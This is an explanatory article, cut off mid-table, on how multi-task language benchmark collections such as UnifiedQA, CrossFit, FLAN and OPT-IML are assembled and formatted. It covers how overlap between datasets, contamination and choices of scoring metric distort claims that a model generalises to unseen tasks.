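# Multi-dataset benchmark collections for few-shot and cross-task evaluation: how they are assembled and how dataset overlap distorts their results

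## What these collections are and what a score on unseen tasks is meant to show

A multi-dataset benchmark collection combines many public datasets for language tasks, such as reading comprehension, sentiment analysis and paraphrase detection, in one format so that a single language model can handle them all. Researchers train the model on some of the tasks and test it on the rest. The first such collections date from 2018 to 2022, when the usual practice was to train a separate model for each dataset. Researchers built them because they wanted to know whether training on many tasks would help a model learn a new one faster. In *OPT-IML*, Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022) assembled one of the largest collections, with 1,991 tasks.

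A good score on held-out tasks is evidence of a general ability only if those tasks were new to the model. This is hard to ensure because people often build one dataset from another.

### Datasets, tasks and data sources

A dataset is a published set of examples with answers. A typical one is SQuAD, which Pranav Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2016. It contains more than 100,000 questions that crowd workers wrote about Wikipedia passages, with the answers marked in the passages. A task is a dataset turned into inputs and expected outputs in one particular way. A data source is the original material used to make a dataset. SQuAD's sources are the Wikipedia passages and the crowd workers' questions and answers.

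A single SQuAD item can be turned into three different tasks. The item asks at what speed a turbine operated. Its passage describes a bladeless turbine that Nikola Tesla demonstrated in 1906, and the answer is 16,000 rpm. *UNIFIEDQA* (Khashabi, Min and colleagues, 2020), the report on a question-answering model of that name, presents the item as plain text, with the question followed by the passage, and the model has to output the speed. Leaving out the passage makes a second task with the same answer, which tests what the model remembers about Tesla's turbine. A third task pairs the question with a single sentence and asks whether the sentence contains the answer. GLUE, a 2018 benchmark of language understanding, includes a task of this third kind, QNLI, which is derived from SQuAD.

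These three tasks are listed separately and have different kinds of input, but a model trained on the first has already seen the questions, passages and answers that the other two depend on.

Researchers do not use "task" and "dataset" consistently. Iyer and colleagues treat them as synonyms and reserve "data source" for the original material. Ye, Lin and Ren (2021), in *CROSSFIT*, define a task as a training set, a development set for tuning and a test set, each made up of pairs of input and output text. By that definition, two versions of SQuAD are two tasks. The number of tasks in a collection is therefore a poor guide to how much independent material it holds.

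### How a model gets information about a task

Pre-training is the first and longest stage. Developers feed the model a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its internal numbers (weights) so that it gets better at predicting missing or following words. They don't choose most of this text with a particular task in mind.

Fine-tuning trains a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, usually inputs paired with correct answers. Researchers use the term "upstream training" for fine-tuning on a mixture of a collection's many seen tasks.

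Few-shot learning means learning a new task from a handful of labelled examples. Ye and colleagues fine-tune the model on 16 examples per class for classification tasks and 32 examples for most other tasks.

The examples can also go into the prompt, the text the model receives as input. The user writes a few solved cases followed by the unsolved one, and the model continues the text. The model's weights don't change, so anything it learns from the examples lasts only while they remain in its input. A test that gives the model only an instruction and no examples is called "zero-shot".

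### The inference from seen to unseen tasks

Suppose a collection holds 26 tasks, A to Z. A researcher trains a model on A to M, then gives it a few examples of each task from N to Z and tests it on those tasks. For comparison, the researcher gives the same few examples to the same base model without training it on A to M. If the first model does better, the natural conclusion is that training on A to M taught it something general that carries over to new tasks. Ye and colleagues made this comparison on a random split of their collection and found an average relative gain of 35% on twenty unseen tasks.

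The conclusion assumes that nothing about N to Z was available in training. No experiment meets this assumption literally, since a model that has read a great deal of English has read something relevant to nearly every English task. A narrower, workable version requires that the training material contain no test item, no reworded copy of one, and no other record of its answer. Iyer and colleagues used roughly this standard. They removed tasks where training on one could unfairly help another, but kept pairs that merely shared a broad resource such as Wikipedia and had unrelated outputs. "Training" must also include pre-training, which the builders of a collection often could not control.

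Even where the assumption holds, "general ability" can overstate what the model learned. It may have learned to give short answers or to pick one of the options offered. These habits carry over to new tasks and are useful, but they are much less than the ability to learn an unfamiliar task.

How much a result supports also depends on how new the test was. Iyer and colleagues built their benchmark to measure three different claims:

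- **New examples of a seen task.** The model trains on some SQuAD questions and answers others. This is ordinary supervised learning, and it supports no conclusion about unseen tasks.
- **A new task of a familiar kind.** The model trains on SQuAD and then answers questions about news articles from a different dataset. The tests that Khashabi and colleagues ran on 12 datasets outside their training set support a claim of this sort, because every one of those datasets used a question format that the model had already met.
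- **A task of a new kind.** The model trains on question answering and sentiment, say, and then has to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with no such task in its training.

The last claim is the most ambitious, and it depends on how someone has sorted tasks into kinds. Ye and colleagues sorted theirs by format and goal, then found that training a model on 45 non-classification tasks helped it with ten new classification tasks about as much as training it on 45 classification tasks did (average gains of 11.9% and 11.7%). They therefore called their own categories flawed. If people's categories don't reflect how similar tasks are for a model, a task of a "new kind" may be no further from the training material than one of a familiar kind.

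Datasets in different categories can also share source data. QNLI is built from SQuAD's questions, but SQuAD is classed as question answering and QNLI as inference between sentences. A researcher who holds out the whole inference category can therefore still train on SQuAD's questions and test on them again in QNLI.

### Overlap, leakage and contamination

Suppose one team turns a school biology exam with a printed answer key into a multiple-choice dataset called SchoolQuiz. One of its questions asks which organ produces insulin. Another team publishes BioTrueFalse, a set of 100 true-or-false statements, and bases 30 of them on the same exam. One of those 30 is "The pancreas produces insulin." Because the datasets have different names and formats, the builder of a collection puts SchoolQuiz among the seen tasks and BioTrueFalse among the unseen ones without noticing the overlap.

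The 30 exam questions are an example of overlap, which means that identical, nearly identical or derived material appears in both the training and test data. They are also leakage, because they give the model information about test answers that it should not have. Suppose the untrained model can only guess, and gets 50 of the 100 statements right. Training on SchoolQuiz teaches it the 30 facts from the exam and nothing else. It now gets those 30 right and guesses half of the other 70 correctly, for a score of 65. All of the 15-point gain comes from the overlap, but from the score alone it looks the same as a gain from general ability.

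Overlap can also do little or no harm. If the two teams had shared only a passage about digestion, and one asked what an enzyme does while the other asked which school year the passage was written for, the training answers would help very little with the test.

Contamination is the presence of test material in the base model's pre-training text. Suppose the exam board had put the paper and its answer key on a website, and the base model's developers had included that page in the pre-training text. Removing SchoolQuiz from the seen tasks would then not be enough, because the model would have been trained on the answers before anyone built the collection. This could make the measured gain too small or too large. If the base model answers the 30 statements correctly with or without upstream training, both scores are too high and the gain between them may be too small. If it produces the memorized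 answers only after upstream training on questions of this form, the gain is too large.

### From decaNLP to OPT-IML

This line of work began in 2018 with decaNLP, the "natural language decathlon", in which Bryan McCann and colleagues recast ten tasks as question answering so that one model could attempt them all. In 2019 Colin Raffel and colleagues at Google introduced T5, a model that takes text as input and produces text as output for every task, with a short prefix naming the task. At this stage, researchers mainly wanted to know whether one model could perform many tasks it had been trained on. In 2020 Khashabi and colleagues introduced UnifiedQA, which dropped the prefixes and was trained on eight question-answering datasets in four formats. They also tested it on datasets it had not seen in training.

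Four collections or training methods appeared in 2021. CrossFit, with 160 tasks, built its experiment around the division between seen and unseen tasks. Google researchers, with FLAN, and the BigScience research collaboration, with T0, phrased their tasks as instructions in ordinary English and tested their models without examples. Sewon Min and colleagues, with MetaICL, trained a model to learn from the prompt itself by giving it prompts that contained solved examples.

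After that, the collections grew mainly by incorporating one another. Super-NaturalInstructions reached more than 1,600 tasks in 2022, each with a written definition. Later that year, Iyer and colleagues merged it with seven other collections to make OPT-IML Bench. They found significant overlap between the datasets in the eight collections, almost all of which included SQuAD.

### Use in 2025 and 2026

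These collections now serve mainly as training data. Developers mix them into much larger bodies of text and test the resulting models on other benchmarks. FLAN appears most often in recent model reports. The name usually covers more than the 2021 release, since Shayne Longpre and colleagues published an enlarged version in 2023 that added tasks from T0 and Super-NaturalInstructions.

Developers typically add FLAN during mid-training, a stage after pre-training in which they train the model on a smaller, better mixture while gradually reducing the size of each adjustment to the weights. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI put 17 billion tokens of FLAN (a token is a word or a piece of one) into the mid-training pool for its open model OLMo 2. FLAN made up 16.6% of the 50-billion-token sample, the smallest that the developers drew from this pool, according to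 *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out which texts a model trained on. *OLMo-Detect* also reports that the developers had first removed the training, validation and test items of their evaluation benchmarks from FLAN.

For the next model, the institute reduced FLAN's share to 5 billion of about 100 billion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the institute kept FLAN because it improved question answering in short trial runs. FLAN also supplies 89,981 of the roughly 2.15 million prompts in the fine-tuning data for the model's instruction-following version. In a preliminary experiment on OLMo 2, adding FLAN to a base mixture of 100,000 fine-tuning examples raised the average over eight tests from 29.0 to 30.3. The largest improvement, from 29.5 to 35.0, came on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning problems, while coding and instruction following got slightly worse.

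Similar proportions appear in 2026. FLAN makes up 4.71% of the baseline mixture in *Introspective X Training* (2026) and 6.38 billion of the 150 billion mid-training tokens of Steerling-8B, the model described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). In *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) reused the Olmo 3 mixture and changed only some of its science and reasoning parts, so their mixture presumably includes FLAN too. These decisions are hardly independent, since all three teams started from recipes that the Allen Institute had published.

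NVIDIA has used similar data even earlier, in pre-training. The pre-training corpus in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) includes synthetic examples in the style of fine-tuning data, for code, science and general use. It is unknown how common FLAN and related collections are beyond the fully open models. Liu and colleagues point out that most developers who release a model's weights document its training data only partly or not at all, so outsiders cannot audit it for contamination.

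Researchers also still experiment directly on the collections to study questions other than performance on unseen tasks. In *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations*, Chanda, Sureka and colleagues (2026) pooled 309 tasks from FLAN, T0, GLUE and other sources to find the best proportions for training. Their method gave more than 60% of the weight to tasks from T0. They judged the results on six separate benchmarks and used none of the 309 tasks as an unseen test. They also noted that the yes/no question set BoolQ and two other datasets appear in both FLAN and SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE.

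The change of use undermines the original experiment. If a researcher repeats a 2021 split on Olmo 3 today, the model has already trained on a large sample of FLAN. That sample probably included some of tasks N to Z, even if the researcher carefully keeps them out of upstream training.

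## Rewriting many datasets into one format

The datasets in a collection come in incompatible forms. SQuAD gives each answer as a stretch of a passage, the yes/no question set BoolQ gives true or false, and ARC, a set of school science questions, gives the letter of the correct option. To train one model on all of them, the collection's builder has to turn every item into a text input and a text answer.

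Rewriting datasets into one format can change a score by tens of points, even though the work looks clerical. UnifiedQA is convenient to study because it covers only question answering and its conversion script is public.

### Four question formats and one encoding

Khashabi and colleagues sorted 20 datasets into four formats:

| Format | Datasets | Example question | Expected output |
|---|---|---|---|
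| Extractive (the answer is a stretch of the passage) | 5 | At what speed did the turbine operate? (SQuAD) | 16,000 rpm |
| Abstractive (the model words the answer itself) | 3 | What does a drink from Narcissus's spring make the drinker do? (NarrativeQA) | fall in love with themselves |
| Multiple-choice | 9 | What does photosynthesis produce that helps plants grow? (ARC) | sugar |
| Yes/no | 3 | Was America the first country to have a president? (BoolQ) | no |

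In all four, the question comes first, followed by any answer options and then any passage, with a separator between the parts. The input has no prefix identifying the dataset or format, so the model has to infer from the content whether to copy a phrase, choose an option or answer yes or no.

An item from MCTest, a set of questions about children's stories, has all three parts. The conversion goes like this:

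1. Write the question: "Who was Billy?"
2. Add the four options, each with a letter from (A) to (D). Option (C) is "A little kid" and option (D) is "The big kid"; the other two are a teacher and a skinny kid.
3. Add the story, which begins by comparing Billy to a king on the school yard, as one unbroken line of text.
4. Put the separator between the three parts and change the input to lower case.
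5. Look up the correct letter, D, and store the text of that option, "The big kid", as the expected output.

The separator is easy to get wrong because it looks like the code for a line break. In the script, *encode_datasets.py*, it is two ordinary characters, a backslash and the letter n. A copy of the project's instructions on Ecosyste.ms includes a warning about this. Testing the model with real line breaks gives it a kind of input that was not in its training data.

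A conversion script can write RACE, a set of English exams from Chinese schools, in three ways: with the option's letter as the answer, with its text as the answer, or with no options in the input. Khashabi and colleagues used the option's text, which makes a multiple-choice answer look like an extractive one.

The conversion loses some information. When several annotators answered a SQuAD question, the script puts only the first answer into the training file, though it turns NarrativeQA's two answers to a question into two training items. The model accepts at most 512 tokens of input, but the average NarrativeQA input is 564 tokens. Since the passage comes last, truncation presumably removed the end of many passages, sometimes along with the answer.

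### How many examples each dataset supplies

SQuAD 2.0, the version of SQuAD that adds unanswerable questions, has about 130,000 training questions, while MCTest has about 1,400. If the builder shuffled them together, 99% of the training examples would come from SQuAD 2.0. Khashabi and colleagues instead drew each question with a probability inversely proportional to the size of its training set, so that every dataset supplies the same number of examples on average. With only these two datasets, half of the examples would come from MCTest, and each MCTest question would appear 93 times as often as each SQuAD 2.0 question.

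UnifiedQA was trained on eight datasets. Its largest version trained for 100,000 steps with 8 questions per step, so it drew 800,000 questions, about 100,000 from each dataset. At least 30,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions were therefore never used, while the average MCTest question was used about 71 times. The repetition doesn't seem to have helped, since the MCTest score rose from 95.0 to 95.6 when Khashabi and colleagues left MCTest out of training.

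Other builders have used rules between equal and proportional draws. Some count each dataset as having at most K examples and draw in proportion to these capped sizes. Others use temperature scaling, which draws from a dataset of size N with probability proportional to N^(1/T). At T = 1 the draws are proportional to size, and as T grows they approach equality.

*Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the report that introduced T5, compared these rules. Equal draws gave the worst result on six of seven benchmarks. On GLUE, they scored 76.1, against 81.9 for temperature scaling with T = 2. But that mixture also contained translation datasets and unlabelled text that were far larger than the rest, and equal draws gave the model too little of both. UnifiedQA had no datasets that were so much larger than the others. Khashabi and colleagues did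 not report a run with a different rule, so it is unclear whether equal draws helped or hurt UnifiedQA's results.

Later collections mostly used caps. *ExT5* (2021) combined 107 tasks with a cap of 300,000 examples. *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (Wei, Bosma and colleagues, 2021), which introduced FLAN, kept at most 30,000 examples per dataset and gave no extra weight for examples beyond 3,000. Iyer and colleagues tried caps from 128 to 16,384. Every capped model beat the uncapped one on average. The best cap was 4,096, but 128 did almost as well, so the exact value seems to matter little once the largest datasets no longer dominate.

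For a collection of just two datasets, with 130,000 and 1,400 examples, the rules give these shares:

| Rule | Share of draws from the small dataset |
|---|---|
| Proportional to size | 1.1% |
| Cap of 300,000 (*ExT5*) | 1.1% |
| Temperature scaling, T = 2 | 9.4% |
| Cap of 4,096 (Iyer and colleagues) | 25.5% |
| Cap of 3,000 (Wei and colleagues) | 31.8% |
| Equal (Khashabi and colleagues) | 50% |

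Temperature scaling is still in use. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the same formula for fine-tuning mixtures. *MedVision* (2025), a benchmark for taking measurements from medical images, used it because one task had 110,000 examples and two others had 5,500 each, so the largest task would otherwise have made up 91% of the draws.

### Choosing the eight training datasets

Khashabi and colleagues ran a pilot study of which datasets help with formats other than their own. They trained one copy of the smallest T5 model on a single dataset, the anchor, and another on the anchor plus one dataset in a different format, then tested both on the anchor's format. For example, a model trained on BoolQ alone scored 51.3 on an altered version of BoolQ, and adding SQuAD 2.0 raised the score to 59.4. Adding NarrativeQA to RACE raised the score on OpenBookQA, a set of science questions,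 from 26.6 to 32.2.

They concluded that in nearly every case, adding some dataset in another format to the training data helps. The evidence for this is weaker than it seems, because their summary lists only the most helpful addition for each test set. On the yes/no questions of MultiRC, a reading comprehension set, the model trained on BoolQ alone scored 64.1. Five of the six additions lowered that score, one of them by 13 points, and the sixth raised it to 66.0. The test has 312 questions, so the gain in the summary is about six more correct answers.

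UnifiedQA trains on eight datasets: SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0 (extractive), NarrativeQA (abstractive), RACE, ARC, OpenBookQA and MCTest (multiple-choice), and BoolQ (yes/no). The pilot explains only part of this choice, because its published tables contain no run with ARC or MCTest as training data. BoolQ helped other formats the least, and was presumably included to represent the yes/no format.

The pilot also makes the later test less independent, because all twelve datasets that Khashabi and colleagues later used as unseen test sets had already been test sets in the pilot. The pilot did not add their answers to the final model's training data, but the scores on them influenced what went into the mixture.

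### Answer format and reasoning

The full model averaged 60.7 on those twelve datasets. Khashabi and colleagues compared it with models trained the same way, but each on datasets of a single format. The best of these, trained on NarrativeQA alone, averaged 45.8.

A gap of 15 points looks like strong evidence that practice in one format builds skill in the others. Most of it comes from three yes/no datasets, two of which are altered versions of BoolQ. Separate averages for the yes/no datasets and the other nine show this:

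| Training data | Nine other datasets | Three yes/no datasets | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive | 46.3 | 13.5 | 38.1 |
| Abstractive | 50.5 | 31.8 | 45.8 |
| Multiple-choice | 54.4 | 6.0 | 42.3 |
| Yes/no | 4.5 | 83.1 | 24.2 |
| All four formats | 56.4 | 73.9 | 60.7 |

On the nine other datasets, the full model beat the multiple-choice model by only 2 points. A model trained on RACE alone scored 55.6 on them. Sending the yes/no questions to the yes/no model and everything else to the multiple-choice model would have given an average of 61.6, slightly more than the full model. That pairing is chosen with hindsight, and someone would have to identify the format of each question, which the full model does unaided. Still, the result suggests that the full model's main advantage was producing the kind of answer each question called for.

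The leave-one-out test supports the same conclusion. Khashabi and colleagues removed one training dataset at a time and retrained the model. Without BoolQ, the score on BoolQ fell from 90.2 to 8.3. Clark, Lee and colleagues (2019) reported in *BoolQ* that always giving the more common answer scores 62%, so poor reasoning cannot explain a score of 8.3. The model must usually have produced something other than "yes" or "no". Its reading was otherwise unharmed, with a score of 93.1 on SQuAD 1.1 compared with 93.4 before.

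Leaving SQuAD 2.0 out of training lowered the model's score on that dataset from 89.6 to 47.3. *Know What You Don't Know* (2018), which introduced SQuAD 2.0, reports that 5,945 of the 11,873 development questions are unanswerable. A model that always offers an answer gets all of those wrong. The model trained without SQuAD 2.0 scored 95.3 on SQuAD 1.1, which supplied the answerable half of SQuAD 2.0. Scoring 95.3 on that half and zero on the rest would give 47.6, almost exactly the observed result. The model could still find answers as well as before, but it had never learned to say when a question had no answer.

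Answer format doesn't explain everything. Removing RACE lowered the score on RACE from 87.3 to 78.5, although three other multiple-choice datasets stayed in training. The model evidently learned something from RACE about long passages or exam questions that it didn't learn from the others. But the two collapses were much larger, and both happened because a kind of answer was missing from training. Khashabi and colleagues concluded that a fairly small set of datasets is enough if it represents every format. A reader of such results therefore needs to know whether the comparison model had any chance to learn the required form of answer. If it didn't, a large gain may mean only that the other model learned to answer "yes" or "no".

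### More datasets in UnifiedQA-v2

Two years later, *UnifiedQA-v2* (Khashabi, Kordi and Hajishirzi, 2022) repeated the procedure with 20 training datasets instead of 8. Depending on model size, the average score rose by 0.6 to 2.7 points on datasets both versions had trained on, and by 1.7 to 4.5 points on datasets neither had trained on. The medium-sized model, called "large", gained the most.

The new model trained for 250,000 steps before testing, and the old one for 100,000. With equal sampling across datasets, each dataset supplied about the same number of training examples in both versions, but the new model had two and a half times as much training in total, which may explain some of the gain.

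For the largest model, two of the unseen datasets, ReCoRD (up from 49.6 to 76.1) and CosmosQA (up from 67.6 to 81.5), account for more than half of the total improvement. Scores on many other datasets barely changed or fell slightly. ReCoRD consists of questions about CNN and Daily Mail articles, and NewsQA, one of the newly added training datasets, uses the same kind of article.

Eight of the twelve unseen datasets in the UnifiedQA paper became training data for UnifiedQA-v2, so nobody can use them to test the newer model on new tasks. The UnifiedQA-v2 paper ends by saying it is unclear whether the model's gains reflect better understanding of language or "mere memorizing of common questions".

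### Four ways of wording a task

UnifiedQA gives the model the bare fields of an item. That works when every task is question answering, but a collection that also contains translation and sentiment analysis usually has to tell the model which task to perform. T5 used keyword prefixes, and many early collections used short field labels such as "question:" or "label:".

Templates are more natural. A template is a sentence or two with gaps for the fields of each example. Researchers wrote them by hand, often several per dataset. *PromptSource* (Bach, Sanh and colleagues, 2022) introduced a tool for writing templates and a public repository of them. Iyer and colleagues count an average of 5.7 templates per task in PromptSource and 8.5 in FLAN. Super-NaturalInstructions instead uses one longer instruction per task, which defines the task and precedes every example.

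Iyer and colleagues printed one item from COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, in four wordings. The premise is that a terrorist set off a bomb, and the model has to choose between "The bomb exploded" and "The bomb was deactivated".

| Collection | What surrounds the premise and the two options | Expected output |
|---|---|---|
| CrossFit | Only the letters (A) and (B) | The bomb exploded. |
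| FLAN | The question "What is the effect?" and the heading "OPTIONS" | The bomb exploded. |
| PromptSource | A request to choose the most plausible alternative, and the word "so" after the premise | The bomb exploded. |
| Super-NaturalInstructions | A definition of the task, a description of the input, and the two permitted outputs | 1 |

These wordings don't contain the same information. Some COPA items ask for a cause and others for an effect. FLAN's question and PromptSource's "so" show that this item asks for an effect. The instruction in Super-NaturalInstructions mentions "cause or effect" without specifying which, and CrossFit's version gives no hint. The options make the answer obvious here, but on a harder item the model could pick a good cause when the correct answer is an effect. The expected outputs differ too, so a model that has learned to answer with a sentence will do badly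 where the only correct output is the digit 1.

Wei and colleagues tested whether instructions matter in training. They trained one model on bare inputs and outputs and another on inputs preceded only by the task and dataset name. Both did substantially worse on unseen tasks than the model trained on full instructions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the bare model, which was tested with instructions after training without any. But the model trained with names also did worse when the test inputs had names in front, so unfamiliar wording doesn't fully explain the result. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021), the BigScience paper on T0, found that it was important to include many different prompts.

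When collections that word their tasks differently are merged, the share of examples from each affects the results. Without reweighting, Super-NaturalInstructions would have supplied 71% of the examples in Iyer and colleagues' merged training data, PromptSource 18% and FLAN 5%. After trying other proportions, they settled on 25%, 45% and 20%, respectively. This raised the zero-shot score on FLAN tasks from held-out categories from 79.2 to 88.8 but lowered the five-shot score on reasoning tasks from 23.4 to 13.1. Both models were trained on the same pool of tasks, so these changes came only from the balance between collections.

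### Choices that change what the score measures

A model that produces free text rarely reproduces an answer option exactly, so the benchmark's builder needs a rule for matching outputs to options. For multiple-choice questions, Khashabi and colleagues picked the option that shared the most words with the output. If the model answers "a small kid" to the question about Billy, the rule counts this as "A little kid". For yes/no questions, the output had to contain the right word and not the wrong one.

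The two rules score a useless output very differently. The model trained only on BoolQ presumably answered "yes" or "no" to almost everything. It scored 0.6 and 1.7 on two extractive datasets, but 14.8 and 20.8 on two multiple-choice datasets with eight and five options per question. The multiple-choice scores are close to the 12.5 and 20 that guessing would give, because the matching rule turned irrelevant outputs into guesses. An average over both kinds of dataset therefore penalizes an unfamiliar format heavily on the extractive datasets and lightly on the multiple-choice ones.

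Rank classification avoids free text by computing the probability the model assigns to each option and taking the most probable one as its answer. Iyer and colleagues used it for every task that came with options. With this method, the model without BoolQ could not have failed by writing something irrelevant, and would probably have scored near chance or above it.

Wei and colleagues pointed out that, with this method, a model may spread its probability over many ways of saying yes, which makes the plain word "yes" look less likely than it should. So they listed the permitted answers in the input, which is why FLAN's version of the COPA item has a heading for options. This also makes the task easier, because the model no longer has to work out what form the answer should take.

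Conversion also drops items that don't fit the shared format. Khashabi and colleagues kept only the Natural Questions items with answers of up to five tokens, and only the yes/no part of MultiRC. Their script skips DROP questions whose answer field is empty. CrossFit also had exclusion rules. Each exclusion is reasonable, but together they favour short answers that a program can check, so a good average score on such a collection is weak evidence of how well a model produces longer answers.

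Some templates reverse the task. Wei and colleagues wrote ten templates for each dataset in FLAN, and up to three of them did this, for instance by asking the model to write a film review with a given sentiment. Reversed templates add variety, but they make task labels less reliable for deciding which datasets to hold out. Suppose a builder holds out question generation as an unseen task type but trains on SQuAD, which is labelled question answering. If a SQuAD template gives the passage and answer and asks for the question, the model practises question generation during training. Iyer and colleagues checked every FLAN and PromptSource template by hand and removed those that changed the task.

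### How much the wording matters to current models

Researchers have often found that small changes in wording produce large changes in score. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) examined how much of this comes from the scoring method. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each. On the harder part of ARC, Gemma-2's score under rank classification ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template. When another language model instead judged whether each written answer matched the correct one, the standard deviation across templates fell from 28 points to 0.5.

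Model rankings also became more stable. For four open models, the average correlation between rankings under different templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, a program that recognizes equivalent expressions gave rankings as stable as the judge model's.

This is good evidence that crude scoring exaggerates the effect of wording, but some effect remains. When people marked a sample of the answers, only 73% of the questions had the same verdict under all twelve templates. On GPQA, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. A model's average can stay stable even if it gets different questions right under different templates. *Trick or Neat* (2025) used eight templates to ask models whether sentences were ambiguous, and similarly found that no template was best overall and that most models varied little.

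Judge models are also sensitive to how their instructions are worded. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two judges compared answers to ten questions under two equivalent sets of instructions, and the preferred answer changed in 5 of 20 cases. That sample is small, and choosing the better of two answers is harder than checking one against a known solution, as Hua and colleagues' judge did. Still, builders who use a judge should standardize its instructions as carefully as the task instructions.

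Prompt wording can still cause failures in recent models. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) reports an evaluation on mathematics problems in which the prompt template used the word "ANSWER" as a placeholder for the result. Qwen3-8B copied the placeholder instead of giving a result in 43.8% of its outputs. Accuracy alone would have counted these outputs as failures at mathematics, so the paper reports the rate of copied placeholders separately.

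## Dividing tasks into seen and unseen, and scoring few-shot learning

Once the tasks share a format, the builder has to choose which to train the model on, which to keep for testing, and how to combine the test results into one score. The CrossFit procedure is a good example because Ye and colleagues published their selection rules, task list and splits. They named the 160 tasks they assembled for it the NLP Few-shot Gym.

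Their best-known result is an average gain of 35% on unseen tasks, but that average is fragile. When another team reran the experiment, about a third of the average gain came from two tasks on which the model failed almost every time, with or without upstream training.

### Choosing 160 tasks

Ye and colleagues started from Hugging Face Datasets, an open library that held 626 datasets in February 2021. They went through it case by case, mainly with four rules:

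- **English only.** They left out datasets in other languages.
- **No searching.** They left out datasets that require a system to find relevant documents first, because that needs a separate search component.
- **No labelling of every word.** Tasks such as marking the names in a sentence depend on how a program splits text into words, and they are hard to score when the output is plain text.
- **No extremely long inputs.** Most models of the time could not take in a whole scientific paper.

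The 160 tasks are less varied than 160 unrelated datasets would be. Three sources supply 28 of them: seven come from ETHOS, a hate speech dataset, eleven from the tweet collection TweetEval, and ten from BLiMP, a set of grammar tests. An average across all tasks gives each of these 28 as much weight as a task from a source used only once.

### Drawing the few-shot examples

Most of the original datasets have thousands of examples, so the builder has to make them small. Ye and colleagues did this in three steps:

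1. Set the test examples aside. These are the dataset's original development set or, if it has none, 20% of the dataset.
2. From the original training set, draw a small training set and a development set of the same size. Classification and regression tasks (those with a numerical answer) get 16 training examples per class, and other tasks get 32.
3. Repeat step 2 with five different random seeds, keeping the test examples the same.

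The test examples stay fixed, so differences between the five scores come from which training examples were drawn and from chance in the training itself.

The few-shot tasks vary widely in how many training examples they have. A sentiment task with two classes has 32, while DBpedia, which sorts encyclopedia entries into 14 topics, has 224. The development set doubles the labelled data. Ye and colleagues used it to choose among three learning rates and three batch sizes, separately for every draw. With five draws, each method needed 45 training runs per test task, which took about four hours on one graphics processor.

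### Eight ways to split the tasks

A CrossFit split has up to three groups of tasks. The model trains on the seen tasks in the upstream stage. Researchers use a second group to tune that training, without updating the model's weights on those tasks, and keep the unseen tasks for the final test.

| Split | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 120 of any kind | 20 of any kind |
| Classification only | 45 classification | 10 classification |
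| Mixed | 23 classification, 22 other | the same 10 |
| No classification | 45 other | the same 10 |
| Held-out inference | 57 other classification | 8 on whether one sentence follows from another |
| Held-out paraphrase | 61 other classification | 4 on whether two sentences mean the same |
| Held-out reading | 42 other question answering | 9 with a passage to read |
| Held-out multiple-choice | 29 other question answering | 22 with answer options |

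The random split imitates the situation of someone training a general-purpose learner on whatever datasets are available. Related datasets can therefore end up in both the seen and unseen tasks.

Ye and colleagues used the three classification splits to test whether it is better to train on tasks like the target or on a broad mixture. The splits differ only in their seen tasks, and each has 45 of them, so any difference in results is probably due to the kind of tasks seen.

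The last four splits hold out one kind of task within a broader category. In the held-out paraphrase split, the model trains on many classification tasks, such as sentiment and topic labelling, but none presented as paraphrase detection.

### Training on the seen tasks

Ye and colleagues ran most experiments on BART-Base, a small text-to-text model with 139 million parameters. They checked some results on T5-v1.1, which they chose over the original T5 because the original had already been trained on some downstream tasks. The baseline is direct fine-tuning, which trains the model on the few examples of the unseen task without first training it on the seen tasks.

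Multi-task training is the simplest alternative. It trains the model on the pooled examples from all the seen tasks, then fine-tunes it on each unseen task as in the baseline.

The other methods are forms of meta-learning, which aims for starting weights that adapt quickly to a new task. The best known is MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning). One round on a seen task goes like this:

1. Take a batch of the task's training examples and compute what the weights θ would become after one ordinary update: θ′ = θ − α∇L(θ), where L is the error on the batch and α the step size.
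2. Test the updated weights θ′ on a batch from the task's development set.
3. Change the original weights θ in the direction that would have reduced the error in step 2.

Multi-task training adjusts the weights to do well on the seen tasks immediately, whereas MAML adjusts them to do well after one more update. Step 3 takes a lot of computation because it requires differentiating through the update in step 1. First-order MAML skips this differentiation, and Reptile makes several ordinary updates and then moves θ part of the way towards the result. To keep the comparison fair, Ye and colleagues let multi-task training use the development sets of the seen tasks too.

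### Average relative gain

The unseen tasks have different measures of success. CrossFit uses seven, including accuracy, F1 (which penalizes both missed and false answers), ROUGE-L (the overlap between a generated text and a reference text) and two correlation coefficients. An average of accuracy and ROUGE-L has no clear meaning, so Ye and colleagues compute the percentage change on each task and average those. They call the result average relative gain, or ARG. If b is a task's score after direct fine-tuning, s is its score with upstream training, and there are n tasks, then

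ARG = (1/n) × the sum over all tasks of (s − b) / b.

In their example, upstream training raises the F1 score on one task from 50% to 70% and lowers the accuracy on another from 40% to 30%. The relative changes are +40% and −25%, so the ARG is (40 − 25) / 2 = 7.5%.

Dividing by the starting score gives very large weight to tasks on which the model starts near zero. Suppose a collection has twenty unseen tasks. One method raises accuracy on one task from 1% to 4% and leaves the other nineteen unchanged. The relative gain on that task is 300%, so the method's ARG is 15%, although the model still gets 96% of the task's questions wrong. A second method raises accuracy on all twenty tasks from 50% to 57%, yet its ARG is lower, at 14%.

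Noise makes this worse, because a relative loss can't exceed 100% on a score that stays positive, while a relative gain has no limit. Suppose a task's true score is 2 both before and after upstream training, but the measured baseline is 1 in one experiment and 3 in another. The relative changes are +100% and −33%, which average to a 33% gain even though the true score didn't change. The correlation measures can also be zero or negative. With a baseline of zero the relative gain is undefined, and an improvement from −2 to +2 is computed as a change of −200%.

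### What CrossFit found

Upstream training helped on average in every split and with every method. These are the ARG scores, in percent:

| Split | Multi-task | MAML | First-order MAML | Reptile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
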